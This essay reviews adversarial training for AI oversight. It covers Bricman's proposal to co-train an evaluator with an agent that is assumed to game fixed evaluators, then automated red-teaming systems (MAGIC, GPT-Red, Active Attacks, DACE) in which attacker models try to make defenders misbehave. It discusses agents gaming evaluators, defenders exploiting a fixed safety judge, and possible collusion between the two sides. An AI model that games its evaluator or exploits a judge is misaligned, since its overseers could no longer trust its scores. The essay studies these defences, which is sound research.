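*Hypothesis Subspace* (Bricman, 2022), a collection of proposals for making AI systems do what people want, suggests using a league for oversight. Developers often train an agent on scores from an evaluator, a model that predicts what people would approve of. Bricman assumed that a sufficiently capable agent will learn to game any fixed evaluator, that people can't improve fast enough to judge such agents themselves, and that even a brief lead for the agent could be catastrophic. He therefore proposed training the evaluator and the agent together and trying to keep the evaluator slightly ahead.

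Each side trains against the other's latest version, as AlphaStar's main exploiters do, and against a mixture of the other's past versions. The past versions are meant to stop the evaluator from forgetting old tricks and the agent from forgetting old blind spots. The evaluator also trains against simulated future versions of the agent and on inputs slightly altered to mislead it. The developer also searches for the input the evaluator rates most highly and uses it as an example of bad behaviour.

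This was a design without experiments, and readers raised several objections. One was that it requires aligning two systems instead of one. Bricman replied that aligning the agent with the evaluator is the easier part, since the evaluator runs on a computer and can give feedback as often as needed.

A harder objection is that nothing in the design ensures the evaluator learns what people want. It starts from a fixed set of good examples and then sees mostly bad ones from the agent, and many different evaluators could fit those examples. Bricman hoped that an endless supply of increasingly subtle bad examples would narrow the possibilities, but was unsure whether it would be enough.

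Another reader questioned the assumption that evaluators can be ranked on a single scale. Suppose only one agent can game a strong evaluator. A crude evaluator that nearly every other agent can game might reject anything from that one agent. The special agent then beats the strong evaluator, which beats the ordinary agents, which beat the crude evaluator, which beats the special agent. This cycle is a good reason to keep past versions.

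Bricman also argued that the two sides wouldn't collude because the game is zero-sum. That doesn't quite fit the proposal, which rewards the evaluator for judging correctly. If the agent behaves well and the evaluator approves, both succeed, which is what the designer wants. An equilibrium between them therefore lacks the zero-sum guarantee, and it doesn't show whether the evaluator's standard is right.

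### Past attacks in safety training

Recent safety training uses a similar arrangement. An attacker model writes prompts meant to make a defender model misbehave, and the defender learns to resist them while still helping with harmless requests.

In *MAGIC* (2026), the attacker and defender take turns training, each against a frozen copy of the other's current version. This is close to self-play, so old attacks can drop out of the defender's training. But a changing opponent can also help. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a single model played both roles and its attacks stayed varied, while an attacker trained alone converged on a few themes.

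In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained an attacker against a varied population of defenders that were learning at the same time, so that it wouldn't overfit to any one of them. The run used about as much computation as some of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs. The attacker found working attacks on every earlier GPT-5 model and outperformed human testers on a set of scenarios from a 2025 competition. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6, its most attack-resistant model at that point. These comparisons test the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of using many defenders. The game isn't strictly zero-sum, because a defender must also finish its original task and can fail at that even when the attack fails.

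Other designs keep past attacks. *Active Attacks* (2025) restarts the attacker from scratch at intervals, much as AlphaStar resets its exploiters, and pools the attacks from every round. The final defender trains on the whole pool, so the latest attacks don't dominate. Of these designs, this is the closest to the average player. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) instead revisits cases that the model handled badly, which is closer to prioritised sampling.

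Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, mix new attacks with old ones that still seem dangerous. For each stored attack, the program counts successes s and failures f and estimates its current chance of success as

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f).

For each attack, the program draws a random value from the range that is plausible given the attack's record. It then replays the attacks with the highest draws, so a rarely tested attack gets another chance even if its estimate is low. The recorded counts shrink by 10% each round because the defender keeps changing. The attacker earns a bonus for covering neglected combinations of 12 risk categories and 10 styles. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this bonus makes the game general-sum. An equilibrium attacker may therefore choose a novel attack over a more effective one, and its mixture is no longer the worst case for the defender.

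Yu and colleagues tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They report that the models resisted unfamiliar kinds of attack better without losing general ability, and that the attacker covered more strategies than attackers from earlier methods.

The program deletes an attack from the pool when its estimate falls below 0.45 and its counts total more than 2. A new attack starts with one success. If the defender resists it in each of the next two rounds, and each replay counts as one trial, the counts become 0.81 successes and 1.9 failures. The estimate is then 0.38, so the program deletes the attack. This saves space, but the defender no longer practises against that attack and could forget how to resist it, as an agent can forget how to play against a member with no weight in the Nash mixture.

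Their measure of forgetting could miss that loss. It takes the attacks that succeeded at an earlier step and averages the change in their success rates since then. Suppose an attack works 80% of the time at the start, training cuts this to 10%, and the rate later returns to 80%. The change since the start is zero. The measure counts the later rise as forgetting only if the attacker was still using that attack, with some success, when the rate was low.

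DACE also uses a fixed model, Qwen3Guard, to judge whether a response is safe. The judge doesn't adapt during training as the attacker and defender do, so a defender could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Bricman's proposal would train the judge as well.
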